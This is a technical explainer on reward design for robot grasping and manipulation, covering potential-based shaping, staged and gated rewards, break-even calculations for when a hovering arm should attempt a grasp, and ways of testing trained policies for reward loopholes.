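The theorem assumes a fixed score, but designers may want to adjust the score during training or learn it from someone's advice. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), Devlin and Kudenko had shown that the guarantee still holds for a changing score if the formula uses each state's score at the time the agent reached it.

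A later method learned the potential from any advice expressed as a reward, such as +1 for moving right or down in a grid whose goal lies at the bottom right. Its inventors claimed that the best policy would stay the same as long as the learned potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and showed that bad advice could lead the agent to a worse policy. The original experiments hadn't revealed this because they didn't test whether the best policy could change.

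Repairing the method restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative leaves the reward unchanged. It biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice at the start of training and gradually reduces the bias to zero.

### The best policy still has to be found

The theorem is about which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find it. If an arm hovers because it has never managed a clean grasp, it may keep hovering even after the form of the shaping reward is changed.

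Distance-based potentials give little guidance once the gripper is beside the cube, because the score is then nearly as high as it can get and is the same for open and closed fingers. A failed grasp that knocks the cube away also brings an immediate deduction. In the exact calculation, this deduction is offset later, because an arm further from the cube has less score left to lose. An algorithm with inaccurate value estimates may not account for the offset and may learn to keep the fingers still.

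The choice of score therefore greatly affects learning, even though it doesn't change the best policy. Klassen notes that the ideal score would be the best achievable return from each state. All the optimal values in the shaped task would then be zero, and learning would be easy. Nobody knows this score before solving the task, but a rough estimate may be enough. In a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time and gives a reward of −1, the estimate is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, and the score combines the number of flags collected with an estimate of the trip's length. Scores of this kind brought "substantial reductions in learning time", according to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

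A grasping task resembles the grid with flags more than the plain grid, since the arm must reach, grip and lift in that order. If the score rises at each stage, the arm can still get more reward after it reaches the cube. Parr points out that a bad score can slow learning and direct exploration to the wrong places. Parr also cites Wiewiora's result that adding potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the algorithm's value estimates at Φ. On that view, the shaping reward is a first guess about which states are good, and the algorithm still has to learn how to get from one to the next.

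### A test on a running robot

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grids or other small problems. Jeon and colleagues tried it on a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid robot. They fixed its arms in place and trained a policy to run at a commanded speed and turning rate by controlling its ten leg joints.

They compared three rewards. The baseline rewarded following the commands and penalized behavior such as high torques and abrupt movements. The second added direct rewards for an upright body, a height near 0.60 m and a regular position of the leg joints. The third used the same three quantities as potentials. They trained each version ten times with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, and judged every version by the baseline reward alone so that the shaping terms couldn't inflate the scores.

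All three versions learned to run about equally well. The potential-based version ended with slightly better performance and reached it marginally sooner. Its training runs also varied less, with a final variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline.

The larger difference appeared when they varied the weights on the shaping terms from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. When direct rewards had large weights, the policy sacrificed running performance to collect them. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful, because a running robot has to lean and sway. The potential-based terms were far less sensitive to the same changes. The theory predicts this, since multiplying a potential by ten doesn't change the best policy, while multiplying a direct reward by ten makes the incentive to collect it ten times as large.

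Even at the tuned weights, the direct reward visibly pulled the robot toward the target height. It ran at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the target, while the robot trained with the potential-based reward settled at 0.639 m. Likewise, rewarding a gripper directly for closeness encourages it to stay close, while rewarding it only for getting closer leaves it free to end up wherever the task reward is highest.

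The experiment is limited evidence about grasping. Its baseline already rewarded the robot at every step for running well, so the algorithm never had to search for a rare success. Jeon and colleagues also left the discount out of the shaping reward, so they tested a close variant of the form in the theorem.

### Scoring the object instead of the gripper

*Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (Zhong and Lee, 2026) applies the potential formula to objects in awkward positions, such as a flat box that the gripper can't get around. The robot pushes, slides or turns the object before grasping it. The score depends on how close the object is to a position from which a grasp would work, not on the distance between gripper and object. Hovering without touching anything therefore leaves the score unchanged and earns no approach reward.

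The method builds its score, the potential, from an existing model that proposes grasps for a given shape. It converts these grasps into ten reference positions of the object on the table, then measures how far a set of points on the object would have to move to match each one. It combines these distances so that the nearest references count most, and the potential rises as the combined distance falls. The robot never needs to attempt a grasp during training. After training, it keeps moving the object until its own estimate of the distance has stayed below a threshold for a short time, then closes the gripper.

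In simulation, a policy with full information about the object's shape brought 84.0% of familiar objects and 77.9% of new ones into a graspable position. The version meant for real cameras, which sees only part of the object, reached 75.5% and 68.1%. Zhong and Lee also retrained an earlier method that aims for a single target position, and it reached 36.1% and 28.8%. When that method could switch to the nearest of the ten references at every step, its results rose to 52.0% and 50.2%. The new policy had an advantage because reaching any reference counted as success, but it also had to leave the object almost still, a condition Zhong and Lee didn't impose on the older method.

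They then tested a real Franka arm on ten objects, five times each, from starting positions where a direct grasp worked only 8% of the time. The arm brought the object into a graspable position in 32 of 50 trials and picked it up in 31 of those, so nearly all the failures came before the grasp. The arm failed consistently only on a slippery, deformable snack packet.

These results support the choice of score more than the potential formula. Zhong and Lee took the formula from the line of work they compare against. Their further experiments vary the number of references and the distance measure, but none rewards graspability directly.

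The theorem doesn't explain the success either. The reward as written consists of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) alone. If nothing else were added, every policy would have the same return over an endless episode, and there would be nothing to learn. The robot could learn from the term left over when an episode ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ), which is larger the more graspable the object has become. Leaving that term in is a mistake when a designer wants to protect a separate task reward, but here it closely matches the stated aim of making the final position as graspable as possible.

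### Why many rewards still pay for closeness

Parr says in his lecture that "everybody changed how they do shaping" after the 1999 paper. But according to Jeon and colleagues, most successful work in robotics has relied on direct shaping, without the guarantee. The grasping rewards in ManiSkill, Isaac Lab and MotrixLab fit Jeon and colleagues' description.

Convenience is probably part of the reason. Jeon and colleagues observe that reward terms in robotics usually depend only on the current state or action. A potential-based term also needs the score from the previous step, so the software has to store that score, reset it for every new episode, and handle each kind of episode ending correctly. Jeon and colleagues call the conversion trivial and recommend it, but their difficulty with the discount suggests it takes some care.

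Rewarding a state directly is sensible when the designer wants the robot to maintain that state, such as running at a height of 0.60 m. A modest proximity reward also does little harm in a task that keeps rewarding the robot for holding a cube up. If the robot arm already lifts the cube reliably, an engineer has little to gain from converting the proximity reward into a progress reward.

The case for converting a proximity reward into a progress reward is much stronger when success ends the episode. The success bonus must then exceed the total reward for hovering indefinitely, but any positive bonus is enough if a correct potential replaces the plain proximity reward.

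## Rewarding reach, grasp and lift in stages

Distance alone gives little guidance once the gripper is beside the object, so designers usually add rewards for gripping it, lifting it and sometimes carrying it somewhere. They have to decide how large each reward should be, when it switches on, and how to measure whether the robot has completed each stage. Each of these decisions can give the robot an incentive to wait.

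### Stacking one brick on another

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, compared several ways of dividing up the same task. A simulated arm with three fingers had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one. They built their rewards from five components:

| Component | Condition | Reward |
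|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is on the second | 1.0 |
| Smooth reaching | Grows as the gripper nears the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Smooth carrying | Grows as the grasped brick nears its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |

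The ranges suggest that each stage's reward replaces the one before it. The arm evidently receives these amounts at every step, since successful policies had returns above 100.

With the stacking reward alone, no agent learned the task. Adding the 0.25 reward for grasping taught agents to pick up the brick, but very slowly. Adding the 0.125 reward for reaching made them learn to grasp much sooner, but they never went on to stack. Only the version that also had the smooth components solved the whole task, in fewer than 10 million steps, equivalent to less than 10 hours on 16 robots.

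Grasping alone did not need shaping here. When the task was only to lift the brick, the first successful policies appeared after about 2,000 episodes with a sparse reward, provided the algorithm updated its networks 40 times per step instead of once. Stacking could not be learned with a sparse reward because random movement would have to produce a grasp and then a successful placement in the same episode.

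### How much each stage should pay

When one stage's reward replaces another's and a failed attempt forfeits all later reward, the break-even chance of success is v/w. Here v is the reward per step for waiting, and w is the reward per step in the next stage.

Under the Popov rewards, an arm earns 0.125 for hovering at the brick and 0.25 for lifting it. If a failed attempt earns nothing, an attempt to lift needs a 50% chance of success to match the reward for hovering. Stacking earns 1, so if holding the brick earns 0.25, an attempt to stack it needs only a 25% chance. With smooth carrying, holding the brick right above the second one earns 0.5, which raises the required chance to 50%.

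So the reward that left agents stuck at grasping made stacking worth attempting at a lower chance of success than the reward that worked. Learning probably got stuck because an arm that had lifted the brick earned 0.25 wherever it carried it, so nothing led it towards the second brick. The smooth term guided the arm there, but also made waiting more profitable. The guidance apparently mattered more, perhaps because an arm holding one brick directly above the other has a fair chance of success just by lowering it.

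Standard rewards in robosuite, a toolkit for simulating robot arms, involve the same trade-off. Its stacking task gives up to 0.5 for reaching and grasping, up to 1.5 for lifting and aligning, and 2 for a finished stack, and the robot receives the highest of these. A robot with its cube aligned above the other needs a 75% chance of success before it should risk letting go. For the last step of the pick-and-place task, the figure is 70%. (robosuite calls that last stage "hovering", but there it means holding the object over its bin, which the designers want.) The lifting task adds up to 1 for reaching, 0.25 for grasping and 1 for lifting, so an arm that only hovers near the cube without grasping it gets up to 44% of the maximum.

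A designer can lower these thresholds by making the minimum reward for each stage clearly higher than the maximum for the stage before it. *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (2025) does this for a robot hand. Until the object is 2 cm up, the lifting reward is 100 times its height in metres, so it is at most 2. Above 2 cm, the reward is 15 minus penalties of up to 5 each for wrong position and wrong orientation, so it is at least 5. Lifting the object just past 2 cm therefore multiplies this reward by at least 2.5, even if the object's position and orientation are badly wrong.

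*Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) instead increases the reward weights by stage, from 2 for bringing the gripper over a handle to 100 for the object's height. It also adds a small reward proportional to the current stage number, so waiting in a later stage brings more reward than waiting in an earlier one.

### Three rewards that went wrong

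Popov and colleagues warn that a small mistake in a shaping reward can make learning fail completely, and describe three unexpected failures of their own.

In one, the arm picked up the brick with a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The grasp component in their table checks only the brick's height, so any hold that raises it 3 cm earns the same 0.25, even if a finger covers the underside that has to fit onto the other brick. The fix is for each stage's test to include whatever the next stage needs, such as an underside that faces down and is clear of the fingers. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, reward a gripper for lining up with a face of the cube before it closes, but they allow an error of about 46 degrees. A gripper that closes horizontally on an upright cube is never more than 45 degrees from the nearest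 face, so it always passes.

In another case, the arm kept holding the brick because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. With the final values, an arm that could stack would still earn far more by doing so, since it would lose 0.25 per step for a short time and then earn 1.0. But an arm that has never completed a stack gets only the loss. The fix is to keep the condition for the grasping reward true until the stacking reward starts, for example with a height threshold that a brick resting on the other one still meets.

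In the third failure, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. The program gives this reward when the brick is 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that the gripper must then be holding it. That assumption fails if the program measures height from the centre of the brick's underside, because turning the brick upside down raises that point by a full brick's height without lifting the brick.

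Measuring height at the brick's centre would stop this trick, but an arm could still raise the centre of a long block by standing it on end. The centre of a 2 × 2 × 6 cm block is 1 cm up when the block lies flat and 3 cm up when it stands on end. Measuring at the object's lowest point is safest, because that point stays on the table however the arm turns the object. robosuite handles a similar problem in a two-arm pot-lifting task by giving no lifting reward when the pot tilts more than 30 degrees.

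### Starting partway through the task

Popov and colleagues also changed where episodes begin, which reduces the need for intermediate rewards. In the simpler version, some episodes started as usual and others started with the brick already in the gripper. This improved learning with all three shaped rewards. Some agents now solved the full task even when rewarded only for grasping and stacking. Agents rewarded only for stacking still learned nothing.

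In the other version, a controller that could already do the task ran for a random number of steps, and the learning agent took over from there. Some episodes therefore began just before the bricks came together, where even an unskilled agent sometimes succeeds, and others began further back. With these starting states, the sparse reward was enough for every agent to learn a robust policy within 1 million steps, less than an hour on 16 simulated robots.

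A sparse reward gives the robot nothing for hovering, so this approach removes the incentive to hover, but the starting states are hard to get. The million steps don't include training the controller that supplied those states, and a team without such a controller would need a human to demonstrate the task.

Over 1,000 random starts, the learned policies lifted the brick in 99.2% of attempts, stacked a brick already in the gripper in 98.2%, and completed the whole task in 95.5%.

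Nouri and colleagues get their starting states without a demonstrator. They train separate policies for reaching, grasping and lifting, in that order. They run the trained reaching policy 500 times, save the simulator's state at each success, and start the grasping policy from those states. Each policy learns only a short task, but the designer still has to write a reward for every stage. Once the gripper is lined up, a fixed program, not the grasping policy, closes the fingers and makes the first small lift.

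### Gates

A gate is a condition that switches a reward on only after the robot has completed an earlier stage. Without one, a robot might collect a lifting reward by knocking the object upwards, or a carrying reward by moving an empty gripper to the target.

*GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gates rewards by distance. A robot arm has to pick up a cube and bring it within 1 cm of a target. The arm always earns up to 5 points per step for being close to the cube. When the gripper is within 1.5 cm of the cube, the arm can also earn up to 20 for commanding the gripper to close, 8 for raising the cube by more than 5 mm, and up to 5 for bringing it near the target. Success earns 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.97, so one point per step is worth about 33 points over an endless episode.

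| What the arm does | Reward per step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers 3 cm from the cube | 4.3 | 142 |
| Grips the cube on the table, 5 cm from the target | 28.5 | 951 |
| Holds the cube up, 3 cm from the target | 37.0 | 1,234 |
| Brings the cube to the target | 47.5, once | 47.5 |

(The figures leave out two small rewards for avoiding collisions and assume that the gripper stays 1 cm from the cube's centre once it has hold of it.)

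The gate works early on, because gripping yields far more reward than hovering and lifting yields more than gripping. But finishing the task ends the episode, which gives up nearly all the remaining reward. The bonus for finishing would have to be about 1,200 instead of 10 to make up for this loss. Alternatively, the episode could continue after success, and the arm would then receive more reward at the target than anywhere else.

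The trained policy nevertheless succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on a real arm, possibly because an arm can exploit this loophole only after it has learned to grasp and lift, so the loophole doesn't interfere with learning those skills. The reward for approaching the target also draws the arm towards the point where the episode ends, and an arm that moves partly at random will often cross that point.

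How tight a gate should be depends on the object. If the cube is 4 cm wide, a point within 1.5 cm of its centre is inside it, so the fingers must be on either side. *FOCUS* uses a much looser threshold of 7 cm for its finger-closing reward, which a hovering arm might collect without holding anything.

Designers also have to decide what happens to the earlier reward when a gate opens. In *CoorDex* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to pick up a bottle while walking, a successful grasp turns the approach rewards off and the manipulation rewards on. Unless the new rewards are immediately larger than the old ones, the robot gets more reward by staying just short of a grasp. *TMA* (2026), which trains a humanoid to open doors, keeps its reaching reward on throughout and gates only the rewards for turning the knob and opening the door. In robosuite's pot task, each arm receives the maximum reaching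 reward while it grips its handle, so gripping can never reduce that reward.

An abrupt gate gives the learning algorithm no signal until the robot passes it. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a gate that rises smoothly as the robot gets closer. Their simulated spacecraft has to approach a tumbling piece of debris, clamp it between two arms and stop its rotation. At long range, the spacecraft earns a reward for keeping its arms still. As the gate rises, this reward fades out and another for following the faces of the debris fades in. A second gate, based on contact, withholds the reward for stopping the rotation until the grasp is good.

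They also had to prevent a different exploit, in which the arms grab the debris and pull it towards the spacecraft instead of the spacecraft flying to it. A penalty would only have discouraged this, so they also multiplied the arm commands by the gate, which leaves the arms almost unable to move at long range. The grasp became unreliable only when they removed the gates from both the reward and the commands. With the full design, the policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials.

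The same idea works for picking up a cube from a table. Nouri and colleagues lock the gripper open while the arm is reaching, so it can't approach with closed fingers and settle on top of the cube, close but unable to grasp it.

### Paying for the transition

A reward machine is a small program that tracks the robot's current stage, changes stage when certain events happen, and gives each stage its own reward. In *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine*, Li, Zaman and colleagues (2025) also reward the change of stage itself. Their robot hand first approaches the object with its fingers disabled. When it arrives, it receives a one-off reward and moves to a grasping stage, which rewards contact points and balanced forces. Success, failure and knocking the object out of reach all end the episode.

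They set the arrival reward above the largest reward available in the approach stage. This rule is sensible, but it has to apply to totals over many steps. The distance term in the approach stage is −e^d, where d is the distance, so it never exceeds −1 per step. In the grasping stage, the terms for net force and torque subtract at least 2 per step. With their discount factor of 0.99, a hand that can't yet make contact loses about 100 by waiting forever just short of the object and about 200 by waiting in the grasping stage. The arrival reward therefore has to exceed about 100 before such a hand gains by arriving. The penalties for failure also have to be large, as with any negative step reward.

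A one-off reward must also be impossible to collect twice. If a program gave it at every step of the grasping stage, the hand could keep collecting it with its fingers open. If the hand could return to the approach stage, it could collect the reward repeatedly by moving in and out, like the bicycle that circled its starting point. The reward machine prevents this because it has no way back from grasping to approaching.

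In 1,000 simulated tasks, the full method succeeded 95% of the time. An earlier method with rewards only for changing stage reached 84%, and one with rewards only within stages reached 71%. These were separately published methods, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference. The advantage also varied a lot by task. For plain lifting, the full method and the one with rewards only within stages both succeeded 88% of the time, but the full method averaged about 340 steps and the other about 460. For pressing, the full method succeeded 96% of the time and the other 29%.

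*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to recognise both the stage of a task and the progress within it. Learning was slower and more erratic without the progress estimate. When the stages were removed instead, final success was lower, and the robot often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

Nouri and colleagues found a way to reward progress within a stage without paying the robot for stopping. Their first lifting reward depended on the cube's height, and the arm exploited it by hovering at an intermediate height without finishing. The new version pays only when the cube exceeds its greatest height so far in the episode:

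Δ(x) = max(0, x − x_max)

The reward is 500 times this amount in metres, plus a bonus of 5 for reaching the target height. If the first version had the same factor of 500, an arm holding the cube at 9 cm would have earned 45 per step, nine times the bonus. Under the new version, the arm earns a total of 45 for raising the cube to 9 cm and nothing for holding it there.

Unlike potential-based shaping, this rule doesn't subtract reward when the cube comes down, so on its own it creates no incentive for the arm to keep holding the cube. TMA uses the same rule for the angles of the knob and the door.

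### Distance to the surface or to the centre

A proximity reward measures the hand's distance from a chosen point on the object. The object's centre is easy to compute and works well for a small cube, but it is a poor guide to where a hand should hold a plate or a long knife.

Mosbach and Behnke (2022), in *Efficient Representations of Object Geometry for Reinforcement Learning of Interactive Grasping Policies*, tested this with a five-fingered hand and 78 household objects. Their reward is

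1/(D + 0.025)

where D is the sum of the distances in metres from the five fingertips to the object's surface. Replacing these with distances to the centre of mass made learning slower and final success lower, because it encouraged the hand to reach for the middle of everything. Removing the term altogether was much worse.

Distance to the surface still doesn't measure grip. A hand that rests all five fingertips on the object earns 40 per step from this term without lifting it. Lifting the object 20 cm earns a bonus of 5,000 and ends the episode. If γ is 0.99, touching is worth at most 4,000, which is less than the bonus, but without discounting, touching for all 300 steps of an episode would be worth 12,000.

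Shukla, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Catch It All!*, compared more options on a robot that catches thrown objects. They trained policies in one simulator and tested them both there and in a second one with different physics. These are the success rates for underhand catches:

| Reward for the hand | Training simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertips to surface | 79.5% | 81.6% |
| Palm to object only | 73.8% | 16.2% |
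| Fingertips to surface, plus contact | 33.1% | 15.3% |
| Time the object stays in the hand | 17.1% | 18.0% |
| Contact only | 9.0% | 5.8% |

All five versions also included a basic reward for the distance between palm and object. In the training simulator, that reward alone worked nearly as well as the fingertip version, and its weakness appeared only under different physics. Contact rewards did badly even when combined with the fingertip distance.

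The fingertip reward depends on the finger furthest from the object, so the hand can't score well by bringing only one finger close. To save computation, the reward treats every object as a ball with an estimated radius, but this brings back some of the bias towards the centre for long or flat objects. Catching also differs from picking things up because the object comes to the hand and the robot has no time to hover.

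### What counts as a grasp

Contact may still work as a gate, despite its poor results as a reward. A gate only has to confirm that the robot is holding the object before another reward starts, and designers use several kinds of evidence for this.

| Evidence | What can pass without a real grasp |
|---|---|
| A command to close near the object | Fingers that close on nothing |
| Contact with one finger or pad | A nudge or a push |
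| Contact with the thumb and another finger | A squeeze too weak or badly placed to lift |
| Height of one point on the object | A flipped, tilted or thrown object |
| Contact and height together | A brief hold that slips |

*Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* turns on its lifting reward when the thumb and at least one other finger touch the object. CoorDex is stricter, requiring at least two fingertip sensors, including the thumb's, to register more than 1 newton and the fingertips to average less than 10 cm from the bottle. TMA gives partial credit for a pinch between the thumb and one finger, and full credit once the thumb opposes two or more fingers.

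Nouri and colleagues count a grasp only if both finger pads touch the cube and the cube has risen more than 5 mm. The check starts at least three steps after the fingers close, and the condition must hold for two steps in a row, so a cube that jumps when the fingers hit it does not count. Their lifting stage is more lenient. Contact with any pad keeps the height reward on, so an arm could in principle earn some of it by propping the cube up on one finger.

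Requiring the result to last helps avoid rewarding accidental successes. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin et al., 2021) counted a stack only if it was still standing at the end of the episode, because objects sometimes landed on top of each other briefly and then fell off. CoorDex includes a reward that grows while the robot keeps the bottle off the ground, up to a maximum at 1.5 seconds. It also reduces the lifting reward when the bottle moves up or down quickly, so throwing the bottle earns very little.

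### A complete reward, checked for places to wait

The following invented example rewards an arm with a two-fingered gripper for lifting a 4 cm cube by 10 cm. Each stage's reward replaces the previous stage's, and the episode continues after success. The software keeps the fingers open until the gripper first comes within 1.5 cm of the cube's centre.

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
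| Reach | None of the conditions below | 1 − tanh(5d) |
| Grasp | The finger pads press on opposite faces with at least 1 newton each | 5 |
| Lift | The same, with the cube's lowest corner at height h of at least 0.5 cm | 10 + 100h, at most 20 |
| Hold | The same, with h at least 10 cm and the cube nearly still for the last 10 steps | 30 |

Here d is the distance from the point between the fingertips to the cube's centre, and both d and h are in metres. Each stage lasts at least until the next begins. The gripper stays close to the cube while it closes, the pads keep pressing while it lifts, and the arm still earns 20 per step during the ten steps before the hold reward. Contact sensors can flicker, so the program should ignore a loss of contact that lasts only one or two steps. Tilting or flipping the cube earns nothing because its lowest corner stays on the table.

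The next table shows how likely success must be before the arm should try to advance. The discount factor is 0.99 and the software bootstraps at the time limit, so one point per step has a total discounted value of 100. In the last column, an arm that fails gets no reward for ten steps and is then back where it was.

| Where the arm could wait | Reward now | Reward after advancing | Break-even chance if failure loses the cube | Break-even chance if failure costs ten steps |
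|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open fingers, 1 cm from the cube's centre | 0.95 | 5 | 19% | 2.3% |
| Squeezing the cube on the table | 5 | 10.5 | 48% | 8.3% |
| Holding the cube at 9 cm | 19 | 30 | 63% | 15% |

The percentages rise with each stage, but so does the arm's real chance of success. An arm that already holds the cube at 9 cm will rarely drop it in the last centimetre. But if the episode ended on success with a single reward of 30, waiting at 9 cm would be worth 1,900 and the arm should never finish.

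The first row needs the most attention because an untrained arm may succeed in fewer than 2.3% of its attempts to grasp. Movement penalties totaling 14 per attempt raise that threshold to 5.7%.

Raising the grasp reward from 5 to 9 would reduce the 2.3% to 1.2%, but it would make squeezing the cube on the table much more attractive. The break-even chance for lifting would rise from 8.3% to 38%, even if a failure loses only ten steps, so the designer would have to raise the lift and hold rewards too. Starting some episodes with the cube already between the open fingers avoids this problem, because it gives the arm easier practice at grasping without changing any stage's reward.

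## Testing a trained policy and finding out why it hovers

After training, a designer can test the policy itself, rather than only calculate which behavior the reward favors. Scoring a good grasp with the robot's own reward usually shows whether the reward is at fault, but that takes some work, so it makes sense to count the lifts and look at the reward terms first.

### Measuring success without the reward

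Reward is a poor measure of success because hovering earns some of it. A test needs its own definition of success, for example that the object's lowest point stays at least 10 cm above the table for one second. *COWBOY* (2026), a framework for training robots to manipulate objects with the whole body, defines success separately from reward. The reward's lift condition is met when the object is off the table and the palm and fingertips are all within 15 cm of it. Success requires raising the object at least 10 cm and moving it to a goal. A robot that raised every object by one centimetre would meet the lift condition in every episode but have a success rate of zero.

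The measure also has to separate a grasp from a near miss. *DenseReward* (2026) trains a model to predict rewards. In one of its tests, a controller uses the model to choose among 28 possible actions at each step, and the score is the smallest distance between the gripper and a can, cup or lemon. This fairly tests whether the model guides the gripper towards the object, but a gripper that hovered over the lemon would score about as well as one that picked it up.

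A policy may be meant to hover. *A Support-Enhanced Granular-Jamming Gripper for RL-based Grasping with Continuum Manipulators* (2026) rewards a flexible arm for approaching the target, slowing down and staying there, because other software and a soft gripper then make the grasp. A test of that policy should count steady hovering as success.

When testing an arm that should grasp, it also helps to sort the failures. A designer might count a trial as hovering if the gripper spends the second half of the episode within 5 cm of the object and the object never leaves the table. Arms that knock the object away, or lift it and drop it, have a different problem.

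Training algorithms usually add random variation to the policy's actions, and people often turn it off for testing. An arm that lifts the cube only when random variation closes its fingers will succeed more often in training than in a test without that variation, so it's worth testing with and without it.

### How many trials are enough

If an arm hovers in a fraction h of trials, the chance of seeing no hovering in n independent trials is (1 − h)ⁿ. For h = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A designer who sees no hovering in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no hovering is seen in n trials, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n.

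| Trials, none with hovering | Upper limit on the hovering rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single case of hovering in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Tests on real robots are usually much smaller. Breyer, Furrer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Task Simplifications to Learn Closed-Loop Object Picking Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran 40 trials per task on a real arm. One policy picked up single objects 85% of the time and another 90%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 70–94% and 76–97%, so the test doesn't show which policy is better.

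Trials also show only how the tested policy behaves under the test conditions. Breyer and colleagues trained five policies with the same shaped reward and different random seeds, and three of the five runs failed altogether. Three hundred perfect trials with one of the other two policies would not have revealed this. Even if none of five training runs produces a policy that hovers, the share of runs that do could still be as high as about 45%. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, therefore tested each reward over five training runs, running five saved versions of each policy for five episodes each.

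### Looking at each reward term

Total reward can rise for a long time while the number of grasps stays at zero. Suppose an arm trains with MotrixLab's weights, 1.5 for approaching and 30 for lifting, in episodes of 250 steps. As it learns to reach the cube, its average approach reward might climb from 0.2 to 1.4 per step, which would raise its total per episode from 50 to 350. The reward curve would look excellent, and only a separate log of the lifting term would show that the arm had never picked anything up.

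The opposite mistake is to log success and ignore the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars in detail. Eight added shaping rewards, but none of the eight described which part of the reward was the true objective and which was shaping. Most compared their policies by measures other than return, which made it hard to tell whether bad driving came from imperfect learning or from the reward. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the two parts separately and reporting the return from each.

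A separate log for the fingers should record what the policy commanded, how far they actually opened, and what they touched. *Lift Task Kinova Drifting Away from Task* describes a gripper that opened and closed often early in training but later stayed mostly open. Since those fingers could move, the policy had probably learned to leave them open. If the fingers never move, whatever the command, the designer should suspect the robot model instead.

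### Scoring a grasp the robot didn't make

The decisive test is to start from the same position as a hovering episode, have a script or a person complete the grasp, and score both episodes with the same reward code. Knox and colleagues propose a general version, which compares the estimated return for an episode with the unwanted behaviour to that for the same episode changed as little as possible to remove the behaviour. If the unwanted version gets the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

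With MotrixLab's weights, suppose both arms take 50 steps to reach the cube, averaging 0.75 per step, and have 200 steps left.

| Behaviour | First 50 steps | Next 200 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers | 37.5 | 200 × 1.5 = 300 | 337.5 |
| Lifts the cube and holds it | 37.5 | 200 × 31.5 = 6,300 | 6,337.5 |

The second row assumes that the lift begins immediately. If closing the fingers and raising the cube took another 20 steps, the total would still be about 5,738. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces the two totals in the table to about 108 and 1,680 but doesn't change their order.

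An arm that hovers under this reward gets about 5% of what a competent arm would get, so it isn't maximising the reward. Either the algorithm has failed to find the grasp, or something in the simulator, the robot or its sensors prevents it. If lifting instead earned a single bonus of 100 and ended the episode, the scripted grasp would score about 138 and hovering 338, and the designer would have to change the reward.

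Simple comparisons of this kind reveal real faults. Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car crashed halfway to its destination and one in which it stayed parked. They could score both drives with nine of the ten published driving rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

Some simulators include the tools a designer needs. ManiSkill's *Demo Scripts* include automatically planned solutions for its cube-picking task and a tool for dragging the gripper with a mouse. ManiSkill can also replay recorded episodes and save the rewards.

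The scripted grasp must use the same commands as the policy. In *Specific Joint Not Moving in Isaac Lab While Working in Isaac Sim*, a user describes a custom gripper whose sliding joints moved properly in Nvidia's simulator, Isaac Sim, but stayed fixed in Isaac Lab, the training software that runs on it. In *Desynchronized Prismatic Gripper Control in RL Training despite URDF Mimic Tags*, two fingers moved together when the user dragged a slider, but drifted apart or slid in the same direction during training. A script that bypassed the training software's controls would have missed both faults.

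One perfect grasp also doesn't show whether a clumsy arm would get a higher return from trying to grasp than from hovering. To find out, the designer can add errors of a centimetre or two to the script, run it a few hundred times and average the returns. If the average is below the return for hovering, the reward discourages the arm from practising, even though a skilled grasp would score higher than hovering.

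A designer can extend the comparison to many episodes by judging which of each pair is better and counting how often the reward agrees. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this count into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. Without ties it equals

(P − Q)/(P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. Take four episodes under MotrixLab's weights: a clean lift (6,338), a lift that loses the cube after 20 steps (668), hovering (338) and a fumble that loses the cube at once (38). A designer who thinks a fumbled attempt is better than no attempt disagrees with the reward on one pair out of six, so the score is 0.67. That one pair is what may keep an unskilled arm from practising.

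Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. All could see the returns for each pair of episodes, and six could also see the coefficient. Landers trained with those six people's rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny and results varied widely within each, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

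### Reports from practitioners

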